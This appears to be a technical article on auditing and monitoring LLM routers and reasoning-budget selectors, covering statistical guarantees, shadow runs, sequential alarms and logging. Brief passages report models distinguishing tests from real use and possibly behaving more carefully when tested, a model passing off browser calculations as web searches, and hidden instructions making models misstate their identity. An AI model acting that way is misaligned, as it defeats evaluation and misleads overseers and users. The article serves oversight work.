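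When a selector has several settings, the best order for testing them may not be obvious. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) divide the audit sample in two in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*. They use the first part to discard policies that another policy beats on every measure, and to order the rest by how likely they are to meet the limits. They then run fixed-sequence testing on the second part. The guarantee still holds because the order comes from separate data.

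The researchers tried Pareto Testing on BERT, a small text model with 12 layers, using 6,480 combinations of settings that let it drop words, stop at an early layer or leave out parts of its attention mechanism. At a total error chance of 10%, Bonferroni would have required a p-value below about 0.0015% for each combination. Pareto Testing used the least computation of the methods with a guarantee on all five classification tasks. On the one task where the researchers compared violations, methods that didn't correct for the number of tests violated the accuracy limit more often than the permitted 10%.

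### Retain, replace or defer

MARC also requires evidence beyond a passing estimate, but allows different ways to calculate it. Its practical version, MARC-P, starts with a frozen menu and a fixed contract. It then uses the bootstrap, drawing 1,000 samples with replacement from the audit records and recalculating each policy's results on each sample. The spread of these results gives an upper bound on risk and a lower bound on coverage, each at nominal 90% confidence.

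A policy qualifies only if its bounds clear both contract limits by at least 5 percentage points. MARC-P then finds the cheapest qualified policy and excludes any that cost over 25% more. From the remaining policies, it picks the one with the largest combined margin on risk and coverage.

The next table shows an invented menu under a contract that allows 30% risk and requires 60% coverage.

| Policy | Cost | Measured risk | Upper bound on risk | Lower bound on coverage |
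|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 29% | 32% | 66% |
| B | 2.0 | 21% | 24% | 66% |
| C | 2.4 | 18% | 21% | 68% |
| D | 4.0 | 12% | 15% | 80% |

Policy A is the cheapest whose measured results meet the contract, but it doesn't qualify because its upper bound on risk is above 30%. The others qualify, and B is the cheapest of them, which sets a price limit of 2.5 and excludes D. MARC-P picks C over B because C has 9 points to spare on risk and 8 on coverage, while B has 6 on each.

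The operator therefore replaces A with C. The operator would have retained A if MARC-P had picked it, and deferred deployment if no policy on the menu had qualified. On RouterBench, MARC-P retained the cheapest passing policy in 8.68% of opportunities, replaced it in 77.11% and deferred in 14.21%. Most of the improvement therefore came from finding a better policy on the same menu.

### What the extra evidence costs

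A fixed margin is a simpler alternative to MARC-P. It requires every policy's measured results to beat the contract by the same number of points, however large the audit sample. Hu and colleagues compared several margins with MARC-P, Pareto Testing and a version of Learn-then-Test that uses Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's. They also tested MARC-S, which subtracts the same correction from every policy's results. That correction is large enough to allow for picking any policy on the menu.

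| Procedure | Deployed | Deployments that broke the contract | Cost per 1,000 requests | Guarantee for the chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest that passes | 91.82% | 32.22% | 0.44 | None |
| Fixed margin, 5 points | 87.72% | 7.25% | 0.59 | None |
| Fixed margin, 10 points | 86.32% | 1.78% | 1.01 | None |
| Fixed margin, 15 points | 82.74% | 0.38% | 1.46 | None |
| MARC-P | 85.79% | 0.73% | 1.07 | None |
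| MARC-S, 2-point margin | 71.93% | 0.21% | 1.13 | Approximate, for large samples |
| Pareto Testing | 84.41% | 0.60% | 1.30 | Holds for any sample size |
| Learn-then-Test | 78.38% | 0.12% | 1.39 | Holds for any sample size |

The costs are in the benchmark's units and cover only the runs whose objective was to minimise average cost. MARC-P's chosen policies cost about 2.4 times as much as the lowest-cost passing ones. Each average covers only the cases in which that procedure deployed a policy, but comparisons on shared cases gave similar results. MARC-P cost more than the lowest-cost passing policy and less than Pareto Testing or Learn-then-Test. The difference between MARC-P and the 10-point margin was small enough to be due to chance.

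MARC-P calculates each policy's bounds as if that policy were the only candidate, then picks from the whole menu, so it can't guarantee a limit on the chance of choosing an unsuitable policy. Its low failure rate is only known to hold on these benchmarks. Pareto Testing had almost the same deployment and failure rates and does have a guarantee, so an operator who must justify a release to someone else may prefer it despite its higher cost. The guarantees of Pareto Testing and Learn-then-Test allowed a 10% chance of choosing an unsuitable policy, and both methods chose one much less often than that.

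The main weakness of a fixed margin is that it does not change with the size of the audit. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the 10-point margin deployed a policy that broke its contract in 4.01% of opportunities when the audit used 10% of the data, and in 0.44% when it used 40%. The rates for MARC-P were 1.34% and 0.42%. The fixed margin therefore deployed three times as many bad policies as MARC-P with the small audit, but did about as well with the large one.

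MARC-P did worse on routers that had learned to choose models from the text of a request. In tests of 48 such policies on ten datasets, the cheapest passing policy broke its contract in 334 of 983 deployments. MARC-P's choices did so in 31 of 828, or 3.7%, compared with 6 of 699 for Pareto Testing and 2 of 616 for Learn-then-Test. On questions from AIME, an American maths contest, 14 of MARC-P's 104 deployments failed. On SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, MARC-P deferred every time, while the cheapest passing policy failed in 30 of 40 deployments.

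The best procedure also depends on how bad a broken contract would be compared with not deploying. Hu and colleagues tried several hypothetical penalties for breaking the contract and for deferring deployment. When both penalties were small, releasing the cheapest passing policy had the lowest total cost. When they raised the penalty for failure a hundredfold, Learn-then-Test did best, and when they also raised the penalty for deferring a hundredfold, MARC-P did. Deferring is reasonable for an operator whose existing system is safe but expensive, but much less attractive if that system is itself dangerous.

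### A router with a limit on lost answers

An auditor can also use an exact limit to set a router's threshold. In *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin and Bauer (2026) built a small classifier, or gate, that estimates from a request's text whether a cheap model can handle it. They sent requests that scored high enough to Mixtral-8x7B and the rest to GPT-4, which cost about 24.5 times as much per request. The method is "conformal" because it sets the threshold using a separate sample of graded requests, without assuming that the gate's scores are accurate probabilities.

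They counted a request as unsafe to send to Mixtral only if Mixtral got it wrong and GPT-4 got it right. The method chooses a threshold $t$ so that, with 90% confidence,

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe}\mid \text{score}\ge t)\le\alpha.$$

The tests used an $\alpha$ of 30% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 20% for MMLU, a set of questions on 57 subjects. They compared the gate with the usual practice of tuning the threshold on a sample without allowing for chance variation in that sample.

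| Test and method | Sent to Mixtral | Unsafe among those sent | Cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, conformal | 36.7% | 28.0% | 35% |
| GSM8K, tuned | 59.6% | 31.7% | 58% |
| MMLU, conformal | 90.3% | 19.1% | 87% |
| MMLU, tuned | 92.6% | 19.6% | 90% |

On GSM8K, the tuned threshold exceeded the 30% limit, at 31.7%, and the conformal one didn't. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from a single split of the data. The tuned router sent about 670 test questions to Mixtral, so its rate could easily be off by 1.8 points in either direction. On MMLU, sending every question to Mixtral would have given an unsafe rate of about 21.6%, so the gate only had to lower the rate by about 1.6 points to reach 20%.

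Strict limits require a much better gate. Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, developed the method for simpler prediction models and worked out when it can succeed. If a share $\pi$ of requests is safe to send to the cheap model, the gate must let safe requests through at least

$$\frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\,\alpha}$$

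times as readily as unsafe ones. For Mixtral on GSM8K, this ratio is 1.28. Now suppose that 7% of safety-critical requests are unsafe to send to a small model and the operator will accept only 1%. The ratio is then about 7.5. A gate that barely distinguishes safe requests from unsafe ones may work for a 30% limit but would be useless here.

The method's threshold search also weakens its guarantee. It starts with the lowest threshold, which sends the most requests to the cheap model, and raises it until one passes. Uddin and colleagues justify this by fixed-sequence testing, but that procedure must stop at the first failure, while their search continues through failures until the first pass. Each additional unsafe threshold it tests adds to the chance that one passes by luck. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their data, so the extra risk may be modest, but the stated 90% confidence doesn't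 strictly follow.

Uddin and Bauer acknowledge that their search relies on the unsafe rate falling as the threshold rises, which it did for over 99% of steps in their data. A safer version would start with the highest threshold, lower it step by step and stop at the first failure. Its only drawback is that it might save less computation.

### When to stop reasoning

Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Thinking*, apply similar methods to a model that decides how long to reason. At each paragraph break in the reasoning, they make the model give a provisional answer and measure its confidence. The model stops and answers if its confidence exceeds an upper threshold. It also stops if its confidence falls below a lower threshold, because the question is probably too hard for it. The lower threshold can rise as the model uses more tokens, so the model has to become more confident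 to continue.

Each threshold can cause a different mistake. The upper one may stop the model when it is confident but wrong, and the lower one may stop it when more reasoning would have produced a correct answer. The operator sets a limit for each mistake, and the method chooses thresholds using questions with known answers. To allow for chance, it adds

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

to the average loss measured on $n$ questions, and accepts a threshold only if the total is within the limit.

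The researchers tested the method with Qwen3-8B on AIME questions, using 50 questions to set the thresholds and repeating the experiment with 40 random splits of the data. The measured risk consistently stayed below the chosen limit with the correction, but many uncorrected runs exceeded the limit, especially for the lower threshold.

The lower threshold saved the most computation when many questions were too hard for the model. With only an upper threshold, the model's confidence on such questions rarely rose high enough to stop it, and it usually reasoned until it ran out of tokens. Adding the lower threshold reduced token use at similar accuracy. It made little difference when three-quarters of the questions were solvable.

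The correction is very cautious for small samples. With 50 questions and 90% confidence, it adds 15 percentage points, so even a model that made no mistakes could not meet a 5% limit. Such a model would need more than 460 questions to meet it. The exact binomial bound is much tighter, with a 90% upper bound of about 4.5% for no failures in 50 questions.

Wang and colleagues tried many thresholds without making the correction stricter as the number grew, although they explain how to do so. With 1,000 candidates and 50 questions, the full correction would be about 30 points instead of 15. They also chose the two thresholds one after the other, which they say sacrifices some theoretical rigour. The method worked in their experiments, but that doesn't establish the stated confidence for a search over many settings.

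An auditor should also check which questions are included when the risk is calculated. The risk for the upper threshold is the number of wrong early answers divided by the number of all questions, including those on which the model never became confident enough to stop. If the model stops early on 20% of questions and gets half of those wrong, this risk is only 10%, even though a user who receives an early answer has a 50% chance of getting a wrong one.

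### Where the guarantees end

All these guarantees assume that new requests resemble the audit sample. Hu and colleagues divided their data at random, so the assumption held by design. Suppose a selector fails on 3% of ordinary requests and 20% of programming requests. If programming makes up 5% of the audit, the overall failure rate is 3.85%, within a contract limit of 5%. If a new group of customers raises programming to 20% of traffic, the rate rises to 6.4%, above the limit, even though the selector hasn't changed.

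Some methods tolerate such changes better than others. The thresholds in *Conformal Thinking* stayed within their limits when Wang and colleagues set them on maths questions and tested them on science questions, or the reverse. But when the thresholds were set on problems with short reasoning and tested on problems with long reasoning, the lower one no longer controlled its risk reliably. A cautious correction can absorb some differences between the audit and live traffic, but an operator can't rely on this because the correction's size accounts only for chance variation in the sample. Unfamiliar requests can cause much larger errors, as they did for the earlier routers on SCRouterBench.

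Changing one of the models also makes the audit out of date, because the auditor graded answers from the old version. Repeating the same test every week after release gives an unsuitable selector a new chance to pass each time.

An average failure rate can also hide failures on a small group of dangerous requests. In the earlier example of a service where 1% of requests are safety-critical, the overall failure rate would be only 3.97% even if the selector failed on all of them. With a large enough audit, it would pass a 5% contract, and the guarantee would be valid.

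A random audit sample contains too few safety-critical requests to reveal much about them. If 1% of requests are safety-critical, a sample of 500 would include about five. Even if all five got safe answers, the true failure rate for the group could be as high as 45%, using the exact 95% upper limit. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 safety-critical requests with no failures, and an auditor would need about 5,900 random requests to find that many. It would be better to collect safety-critical requests separately.

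The contract can then set a separate limit for each group. If the selector has to meet all of them, the auditor can use the largest p-value, as for risk and coverage, and doesn't need a stricter standard for each group. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues similarly limited the loss of accuracy both on average and for the worst-affected class of answers. As they relaxed the limit on the average, the limit on the worst class began to determine which settings were acceptable. But the method needs enough examples from every group and can't protect a group that nobody defined.

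Finally, the benchmarks measure whether answers are correct, not how much harm a wrong one could do. The most demanding contract in the MARC study allowed a 30% loss, which is too high for questions about medicines. The gate's definition of "unsafe" also leaves out requests on which both models fail. That is sensible for judging the router, which didn't cause those failures, but users can still get dangerous answers that count as safe in the audit.

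Learn-then-Test can use a loss that reflects harm, as long as every loss lies between 0 and 1. For example, an auditor could give a dangerous error a loss of 1 and a trivial one 0.02. The exact binomial limit doesn't apply to such losses, but Angelopoulos and colleagues provide a more general test that does. Choosing the losses is harder, since people may disagree about how many trivial errors are as bad as one dangerous one. An auditor can avoid that comparison by setting a separate limit for dangerous errors.

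Declining to answer can also cause harm. In Hu and colleagues' contracts, a declined request reduces coverage but adds nothing to risk. A selector could therefore meet a 60% coverage requirement while declining every request from a person in crisis. If declining such a request could leave someone without help, the auditor should count the refusal as a failure or check what happens to the person next.

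## Monitoring a selector in live traffic

The made-up service with 100,000 requests a day can also show how an operator would notice a selector going wrong after release. Its selector used to send 70,000 requests a day to the small model and all 1,000 safety-critical requests to the large one. It now sends 600 of the safety-critical requests to the small model, which causes 42 extra failures a day. All these figures are invented.

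### Signals that need no graded answers

The simplest signal is the share of requests that each model gets. The small model's share of all traffic rises from 70.0% to 70.6%, a change that the usual difference between a weekday and a Sunday could easily hide. The change is much larger within a group of similar requests. Suppose a rough classifier flags 2,500 requests a day as possibly safety-critical, but only 500 of them are, and it misses half of all safety-critical requests. The small model's share of the flagged requests would still rise from 56% to 68%, while chance alone moves it by about one point. The operator could see this on the first day without grading any answers.

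Group shares reveal a change in the selector or in the requests it receives. They don't reveal a selector that was wrong from the start, because the operator has no healthy period to compare it with. They also don't reveal that a model has got worse. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes developers who found in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions and writing code differently, although nobody had announced an update and no monitoring alert had fired. If the small model changed in the same way, its share of every group could stay the same.

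For a model that sets its own budget, the operator can track the share of turns with no reasoning. Suppose the large model normally skips reasoning on 2% of the 400 safety-critical requests it still receives each day. That is 8 requests, give or take 3, so a rise to 40 would be obvious. This count wouldn't change if the model cut its reasoning from 2,000 tokens to 50, so the operator should also track the number of reasoning tokens. Neither measure would reveal whether software discards the reasoning afterwards.

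A second selector can run alongside the first without affecting any answers. The version from before the change is a good choice because it would route all 600 misrouted requests differently. If the two versions also differed on 3% of ordinary requests, there would be 3,570 disagreements a day. About 17% of these would be safety-critical requests, compared with 1% of all traffic, so reviewers could start with the disagreements. The comparison misses requests that both selectors get wrong, and there may be many of these if both were trained on the same data.

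The operator can also plant test requests whose right allocation is known, such as a question about a child who has swallowed too many tablets, which should go to the large model. If 60% of such requests now go to the small model, the chance that five planted requests all reach the large one is 1%. Planted requests therefore detect an outage or a large change within minutes, but only for the kinds of request the operator has planted.

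Planted requests should also look like real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests. It classified at least 98.9% of conventional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. A model that decides how long to reason might respond to the same cues and reason more carefully on a planted request than on a real one.

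*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review of monitoring methods, concludes that indirect signals are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether they do harm. In the example, the small model's share of flagged requests would have risen by the same 12 points even if it had answered all of them perfectly. To measure the harm, the operator needs to know how the large model would have answered.

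### Running the request again

The operator can get the large model's answer from a shadow run and then grade both answers. If the two models' failures are independent, only the small model would fail on about 47.5 of the 600 misrouted requests and only the large model on about 5.5, which accounts for the 42 extra failures.

*Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets* (Lee and Wong, 2026) makes shadow runs a permanent part of a router. Every request has a small random chance of going to all the approved models, which lets the operator distinguish a bad routing decision from a change in a model. If the small model starts failing more often on the same kinds of request, the model has changed. If its failure rate on each kind stays steady but it receives more of the hard kinds, the selector or the traffic has changed.

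Lee and Wong tested this in a simulation with 4,800 requests and two rounds of model updates. A router that kept relearning from recent shadow runs achieved 97 to 98% as much value as one that knew each model's true current performance. The conditions were favorable, because the simulation ran 28% of requests on every model. The router learned from the latest 700 requests, of which about 196 had shadow runs. With a 1% sample, the service in the example would collect 196 shadow runs in under five hours, but would need almost 20 days to collect 196 for safety-critical requests.

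OpenAI has used real traffic in a similar way, but to predict a new model's faults rather than to check a router. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had another model write the next answer. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For those whose rate later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

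Williams and colleagues' largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned the model's habit of using the browser as a calculator and presenting this as a web search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. The main reason seems to have been that they generated the new answers in a different setup from the one that served ChatGPT's users. Auditors of a selector should therefore also rerun some requests on the model that first answered them. If the small model fails more often in shadow runs than it did for users, the test setup is distorting the comparison.

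### Reassigning requests at random

An operator can also learn about the other model from answers that users actually receive. To do this, the system overrides the selector at random on a small share of requests and logs the probability of each choice. The failure rate that model $a$ would have if it answered everything is then approximately

$$\hat V_a = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]}{h(a\mid x_i)}\,y_i.$$

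Here $n$ is the number of requests, $y_i$ is 1 if the answer to request $i$ failed and 0 otherwise, and $h(a\mid x_i)$ is the system's probability of choosing model $a$ for that request. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[a_i=a]$ keeps only the requests that model $a$ answered. If a model had a one in ten chance of receiving a request and failed on it, that failure counts as ten. This is the inverse-probability estimator, which *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) traces to Horvitz and Thompson (1952).

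Suppose a different service receives 10,000 questions about medicines. Its selector sends the 6,000 that look easy to the small model and the 4,000 that look hard to the large model, except for a random 10% of each group, which it sends to the other model.

| Questions | Model | Probability | Answers | Failures | Failures divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look easy | Small | 0.9 | 5,400 | 162 | 180 |
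| Look easy | Large | 0.1 | 600 | 6 | 60 |
| Look hard | Small | 0.1 | 400 | 80 | 800 |
| Look hard | Large | 0.9 | 3,600 | 180 | 200 |

The raw failure rates are close, at 4.2% for the small model and 4.4% for the large one, because the selector gave the large one most of the hard questions. The weighted failures total 980 for the small model and 260 for the large one out of 10,000 questions, or 9.8% and 2.6%.

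The method in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) requires the selector to choose with some randomness, so that every action under study has a chance of being chosen. A selector that always picks the action with the highest score gives the others no chance, so even a year of its logs can't show how they would have compared.

The system must also record each probability when it makes the choice. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a deployed health coach whose developers had to reconstruct these probabilities later by fitting a model to the logs. Any errors in the reconstructed probabilities carry over into the estimated failure rates.

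Very small probabilities make the estimate unstable. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a new treatment that most patients receive with probability 1/5 but a small high-risk group receives with probability 1/1,000. One bad outcome in that group would count as 1,000. A "doubly robust" estimator reduces this noise by predicting the outcome of every request and using the weighted results only to correct the predictions. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that giving all actions equal probabilities can also lead to very inaccurate estimates in small samples.

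Shadow runs are more efficient because they show how both models do on the same request. Unlike shadow runs, random reassignment can measure what users do after reading the other model's answer, such as asking again or giving up.

### Looking where the failures are

Shadow tests on a uniform 1% of the first service's traffic would cover 1,000 requests a day. Only 6 of these would be misrouted safety-critical requests, and they would reveal an average of 0.42 extra failures a day. The first extra failure could easily take several days to appear. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes the general problem, which is that a random sample gives an unbiased estimate, but a very noisy one when failures are rare.

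Stratified sampling divides the traffic into groups and samples some more heavily than others. If a perfect flag marked every safety-critical request and the operator tested 20% of them, the sample would include 120 misrouted requests and 8.4 extra failures a day. If the flag found only half of these requests, the sample would include 60 misrouted requests and 4.2 extra failures a day, which is still ten times as many as in the uniform sample.

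That calculation assumes the flag finds misrouted requests as easily as correctly routed ones. But the selector probably sent those 600 requests to the small model because it failed to recognise them as safety-critical. A flag that used the same features could mark the 400 requests the selector recognised and none of the 600 it missed. It would find 40% of all safety-critical requests, which sounds acceptable, but the sample would contain 80 correctly routed requests and no misrouted ones, so the operator would conclude that nothing was wrong. The small model's share of flagged requests wouldn't rise either.

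The flag should therefore use information that the selector doesn't have, which is possible because a monitor can work slowly and after the fact. For example, a user might ask "Is eight too many?" and mention only in the next message that they mean sleeping pills. The selector had to choose a model from the first message, but a larger model that reads the whole conversation an hour later can recognise the danger. The operator should measure how many safety-critical requests the flag finds among those that the small model answered, since the overall figure can be misleading.

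Even a good flag misses some requests, so the operator should also test 1% of the unflagged ones. Suppose the flag finds 300 of the 600 misrouted requests. Each day, the 20% sample reveals 4.2 extra failures and the 1% sample reveals 0.21. Each failure in the first sample represents 5 and each one in the second represents 100, so the estimated total is

$$4.2\times 5 + 0.21\times 100 = 42.$$

Without the uniform sample, the operator would have estimated 21 extra failures and missed the other half. However, the estimate of 21 unflagged failures a day is noisy, and would still have a standard error of about 9 after 30 days.

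Using an uninformative flag to choose which requests to check can be worse than using no flag. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a customer checks whether a contractor has fine-tuned a model properly. In its simulations, when the data used to choose what to check showed no sign of a fault, targeted sampling required more checks than uniform sampling.

### Checking every day

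An operator will want to look at the results every morning, but ordinary significance tests assume that the data are tested only once. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated the chance of at least one false alarm when researchers repeatedly test accumulating data at the 5% level and the two treatments are equally good. It is 19% after 10 tests, 37% after 100 and 53% after 1,000. He recommended a stricter level for each test, about 1% for ten tests. That requires researchers to decide the number of tests in advance, which an operator monitoring a service indefinitely can't do.

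The problem is just as serious for language models. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) repeated a test at the 5% level on a moving window of recent data each time a new observation arrived. This common method raised a false alarm in 75% of the data streams where nothing had changed.

E-values solve this by treating the evidence as winnings from a series of fair bets. For each shadow run of a safety-critical request that the small model answered, let $d$ be 1 if only the small model failed, −1 if only the large one did, and 0 if they did equally well. The operator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half of it each time that the small model is worse. After $n$ runs, the stake is

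$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1+\tfrac12 d_i\right).$$

A failure by the small model alone multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a failure by the large model alone halves it. If the models are equally good, the two kinds of failure are equally likely, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a stake ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. The operator can therefore check the stake after every request, raise an alarm when it reaches 20, and keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at 5% or less.

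Eight failures by the small model alone would raise the stake to 25.6 and trigger the alarm. At the failure rates in the example, this typically takes about 116 shadow runs. The perfect flag would provide enough runs in one day, the flag that finds half in two days, and the uniform 1% sample in 19 days.

Confidence sequences apply the same idea to estimates. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals $[L_t,U_t]$ that all contain the true value $\theta$ with high probability:

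$$\Pr\big(\theta\in[L_t,U_t]\ \text{for every } t\big)\ge 1-\alpha.$$

Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, developed confidence sequences that require few assumptions about the data and keep narrowing as data accumulate. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, use them in a monitor that ignores harmless changes. It raises an alarm only when the lower limit on the live failure rate exceeds the upper limit on the original rate by more than a tolerance that the operator sets.

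Companies already use these methods for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on live users. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) adapted significance tests so that people could watch the results continuously. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a service that Adobe released. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses confidence sequences to stop an evaluation once its result is precise enough. *SLICE* (2026) is closer to monitoring a selector because it estimates the share of requests that a different model answered, but its researchers simulated the routing.

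The monitor should test each group of requests separately. When Li confined a mild decline in quality to one topic, separate tests detected it, but a test that pooled all the topics never did, even when a strong grader checked 30% of the answers. With ten groups, the operator would raise the alarm threshold from 20 to 200 to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%. Detection would then take about 206 shadow runs in the affected group instead of 116.

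A long healthy period can also delay an alarm. Suppose the operator tests 120 requests a day for a month, and each model fails alone on 1% of them. The stake would typically shrink to about 1/30,000, and a later fault would take more than four days to detect instead of one. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting new tests regularly and raising an alarm when any of them does. The operator then controls the average rate of false alarms, but can no longer keep the chance of ever having one at 5%.

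None of this limits the chance of missing a fault, as *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points out about sequential tests. An operator should therefore calculate beforehand how long the monitor would take to detect the smallest fault that matters.

### Cost, privacy and unreliable graders

Shadow runs add little computation. If the small model uses 1 unit of compute per request and the large one uses 10, testing 20% of the 2,500 flagged requests and 1% of the others would add about 3% to the service's total.

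Grading can cost more. The sample contains about 1,475 pairs of answers a day, which would take people 49 hours to grade at two minutes a pair. Only about 105 of the pairs concern safety-critical requests, so people could grade those in three and a half hours if a model picked them out first. Li reports that a strong model costs about 0.16 cents per grade, so grading all 2,950 answers automatically would cost less than $5 a day. Li also tested a monitor that checks few answers at first and more as evidence of a fault accumulates. It cost less than checking a fixed 30% of answers but took longer to detect a fault.

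Privacy is a stronger objection, because a shadow run makes another copy of someone's conversation and may lead to a stranger reading it. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They left out temporary chats and business customers, and published only totals. These limits are reasonable, but the results may not apply to the people left out, who might include many of those with the most sensitive questions.

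An operator can reduce the risk by running the second model and the grader inside the production system and keeping only the grades. If even that isn't allowed, *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) proposes comparing summaries of live traffic with the operator's test sets. The comparison can show that the tests no longer resemble real use, but not which model would have answered better.

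Automatic graders make mistakes, which matter most when they favour one model. Suppose the small model's true failure rate is 8% and the large model's is 1%. A grader that wrongly fails 3% of good answers and passes 20% of bad ones from either model would report rates of 9.2% and 3.8%. The difference shrinks, but the operator can still tell which model is better. If the grader instead passed 90% of the small model's bad answers because they were fluently written, the small model's reported rate would fall to 3.6%, making it look slightly safer than the large one. People therefore need to check a random sample of grades for each model.

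A grader can also change without warning, since it is usually a language model that another company may update. To detect this, Li has the current grader repeatedly score a fixed set of answers that people have already graded. A change in the monitored service can't affect those answers, so if their scores move, the grader has changed. This method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs with a real change of grader version, and in 110 of 120 runs where a stricter prompt changed the grader's scores.

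### Actions that cannot be repeated

Shadow runs are harder to do with agents, because an agent's actions change what happens next. If the small model has already cancelled an order, the large model can't start from the same situation, and the operator doesn't want it to cancel another order.

Replaying the logged results of the first model's actions isn't enough. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt their working environment and let a different model continue. After an early switch, only 3 to 8% of the remaining logged steps matched what happened. Gonuguntla also restarted the same model from the same points to control for ordinary randomness, and these runs diverged too, but less. After an early switch from the larger model to the smaller one, 77% of runs differed at the very next action, compared with 6% of the controls.

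Predictions based on the logs were wrong in all five cases where the predicted or actual result was a success. There were so few such cases because the models were small and solved at most 3% of the tasks on their own.

Random reassignment has a similar problem if the system chooses a model at every step. If it followed the selector with 90% probability each time, only 0.5% of logged 50-step runs would follow the selector throughout, so each of those would have to represent almost 200 runs. Choosing a model once for the whole task avoids this, because each task then has only one probability.

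In a shadow run, the operator can give the second model a copy of the files or simulate its tools. Williams and colleagues used a language model to imitate tool results in OpenAI's internal coding work. When the simulator had access to the original conversation, the code and past tool results, another model could barely tell a simulated run from a real one. But a simulated payment system can't show what a real one would have done. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) acknowledges this limit in tests of customer-service agents at the bank Nubank, where simulated tools left real side effects untested.

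A safer option is to stop the second model just before its first irreversible action and compare what the two models were about to do. This misses later mistakes, but it would catch an agent that was about to delete the wrong database.

### Giving someone the weaker model

Randomly sending a question about an overdose to a weaker model as an experiment would be hard to defend, because users haven't agreed to it and the operator has good reason to expect a worse answer. *SeqRoute* (2026) trains a router only on previously collected data, so training requires no such experiments.

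An audit for under-allocation never needs to move anyone to the weaker model, because the system can randomise in one direction, sending some requests from the small model to the large one. Every request then has some chance of reaching the large model, so the inverse-probability estimator can calculate how often that model would fail. If the system moved 10% of the flagged requests that would have gone to the small model, 30 misrouted safety-critical requests a day would get the large model instead, preventing about two failures. The operator couldn't use this method to estimate how well the small model would do on requests it never receives, but could use shadow runs for that.

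Shadow runs don't make anyone's answer worse, but they can reveal that someone has already received a dangerous one. The operator should decide in advance how to correct such an answer and what to do when the monitor raises an alarm. In the example, the obvious response is to send the whole flagged group to the large model while engineers investigate. Pocock made a similar point about cancer trials, where a stopping rule is meant to spare patients the inferior treatment once the difference is clear.

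### What to log

An auditor can't reconstruct most of this information later, so the system has to record it when each request arrives. The minimum record has six parts.

| Record | What it allows an auditor to do |
|---|---|
| Time, length of the request, its group, and the version of the classifier that assigned the group | Calculate each model's share of each group |
| Selector version, its input features, its score for every available action, and the cost weight or threshold | Run the selector again and check its choice |
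| Chosen action, the probability of each action, and any override by a usage limit, safety classifier or fault | Estimate what other choices would have done, and separate the selector's decisions from overrides |
| Model version, server type, effort level and who set it, output cap, and system prompt version | Check that the request got the model and budget that the selector chose |
| Number of reasoning tokens, earlier reasoning included in the request, length of the answer, and why it ended | Find reasoning that the model skipped, the software discarded or the output cap cut short |
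| Chance of selection for a shadow run, the second model and its settings, both grades, and the grader's version | Weight the results correctly and repeat the grading |

These records contain almost nothing from the conversation except the features, which may need protection because they can reveal what the request was about. At two kilobytes per request, the service in the example would store about 200 megabytes a day. It would need to keep the text only for requests in the audit sample.

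The auditor also needs to know that nobody has changed the records. *CascadeLedger* (2026) freezes the record of each cascade run before anyone grades the answer, and calculates a hash, a short code that stops matching if someone edits the record. It also logs models that the cascade skipped because they were unavailable or too expensive. An auditor can then check whether the router followed its budget and whether it used information it shouldn't have had when it chose, such as a later model's answer.

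## What people outside the company can check

An auditor with the operator's logs can rerun the selector, but everyone else has only the answers, the bill and whatever the company publishes. With enough answers, an outsider can sometimes tell which model produced them. It is much harder to tell whether that model was a good choice.

### Comparing answers with a known model

Asking a model to identify itself works poorly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family and developer, but correctly answered direct questions about their size or compression less than 5% of the time. Hidden instructions also usually made them claim another identity. A model name in a response record, like the one in Codex's logs, is more useful, but it is still the operator's statement.

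Someone who has a copy of the advertised model could run it and compare its answers with the service's. The answers won't match word for word, because models generate text partly at random. Cai and colleagues turned that randomness off and sent 100 prompts to several commercial services, but no service's output ever exactly matched the output from their own copies of the models. Differences in hardware and software are enough to change an answer.

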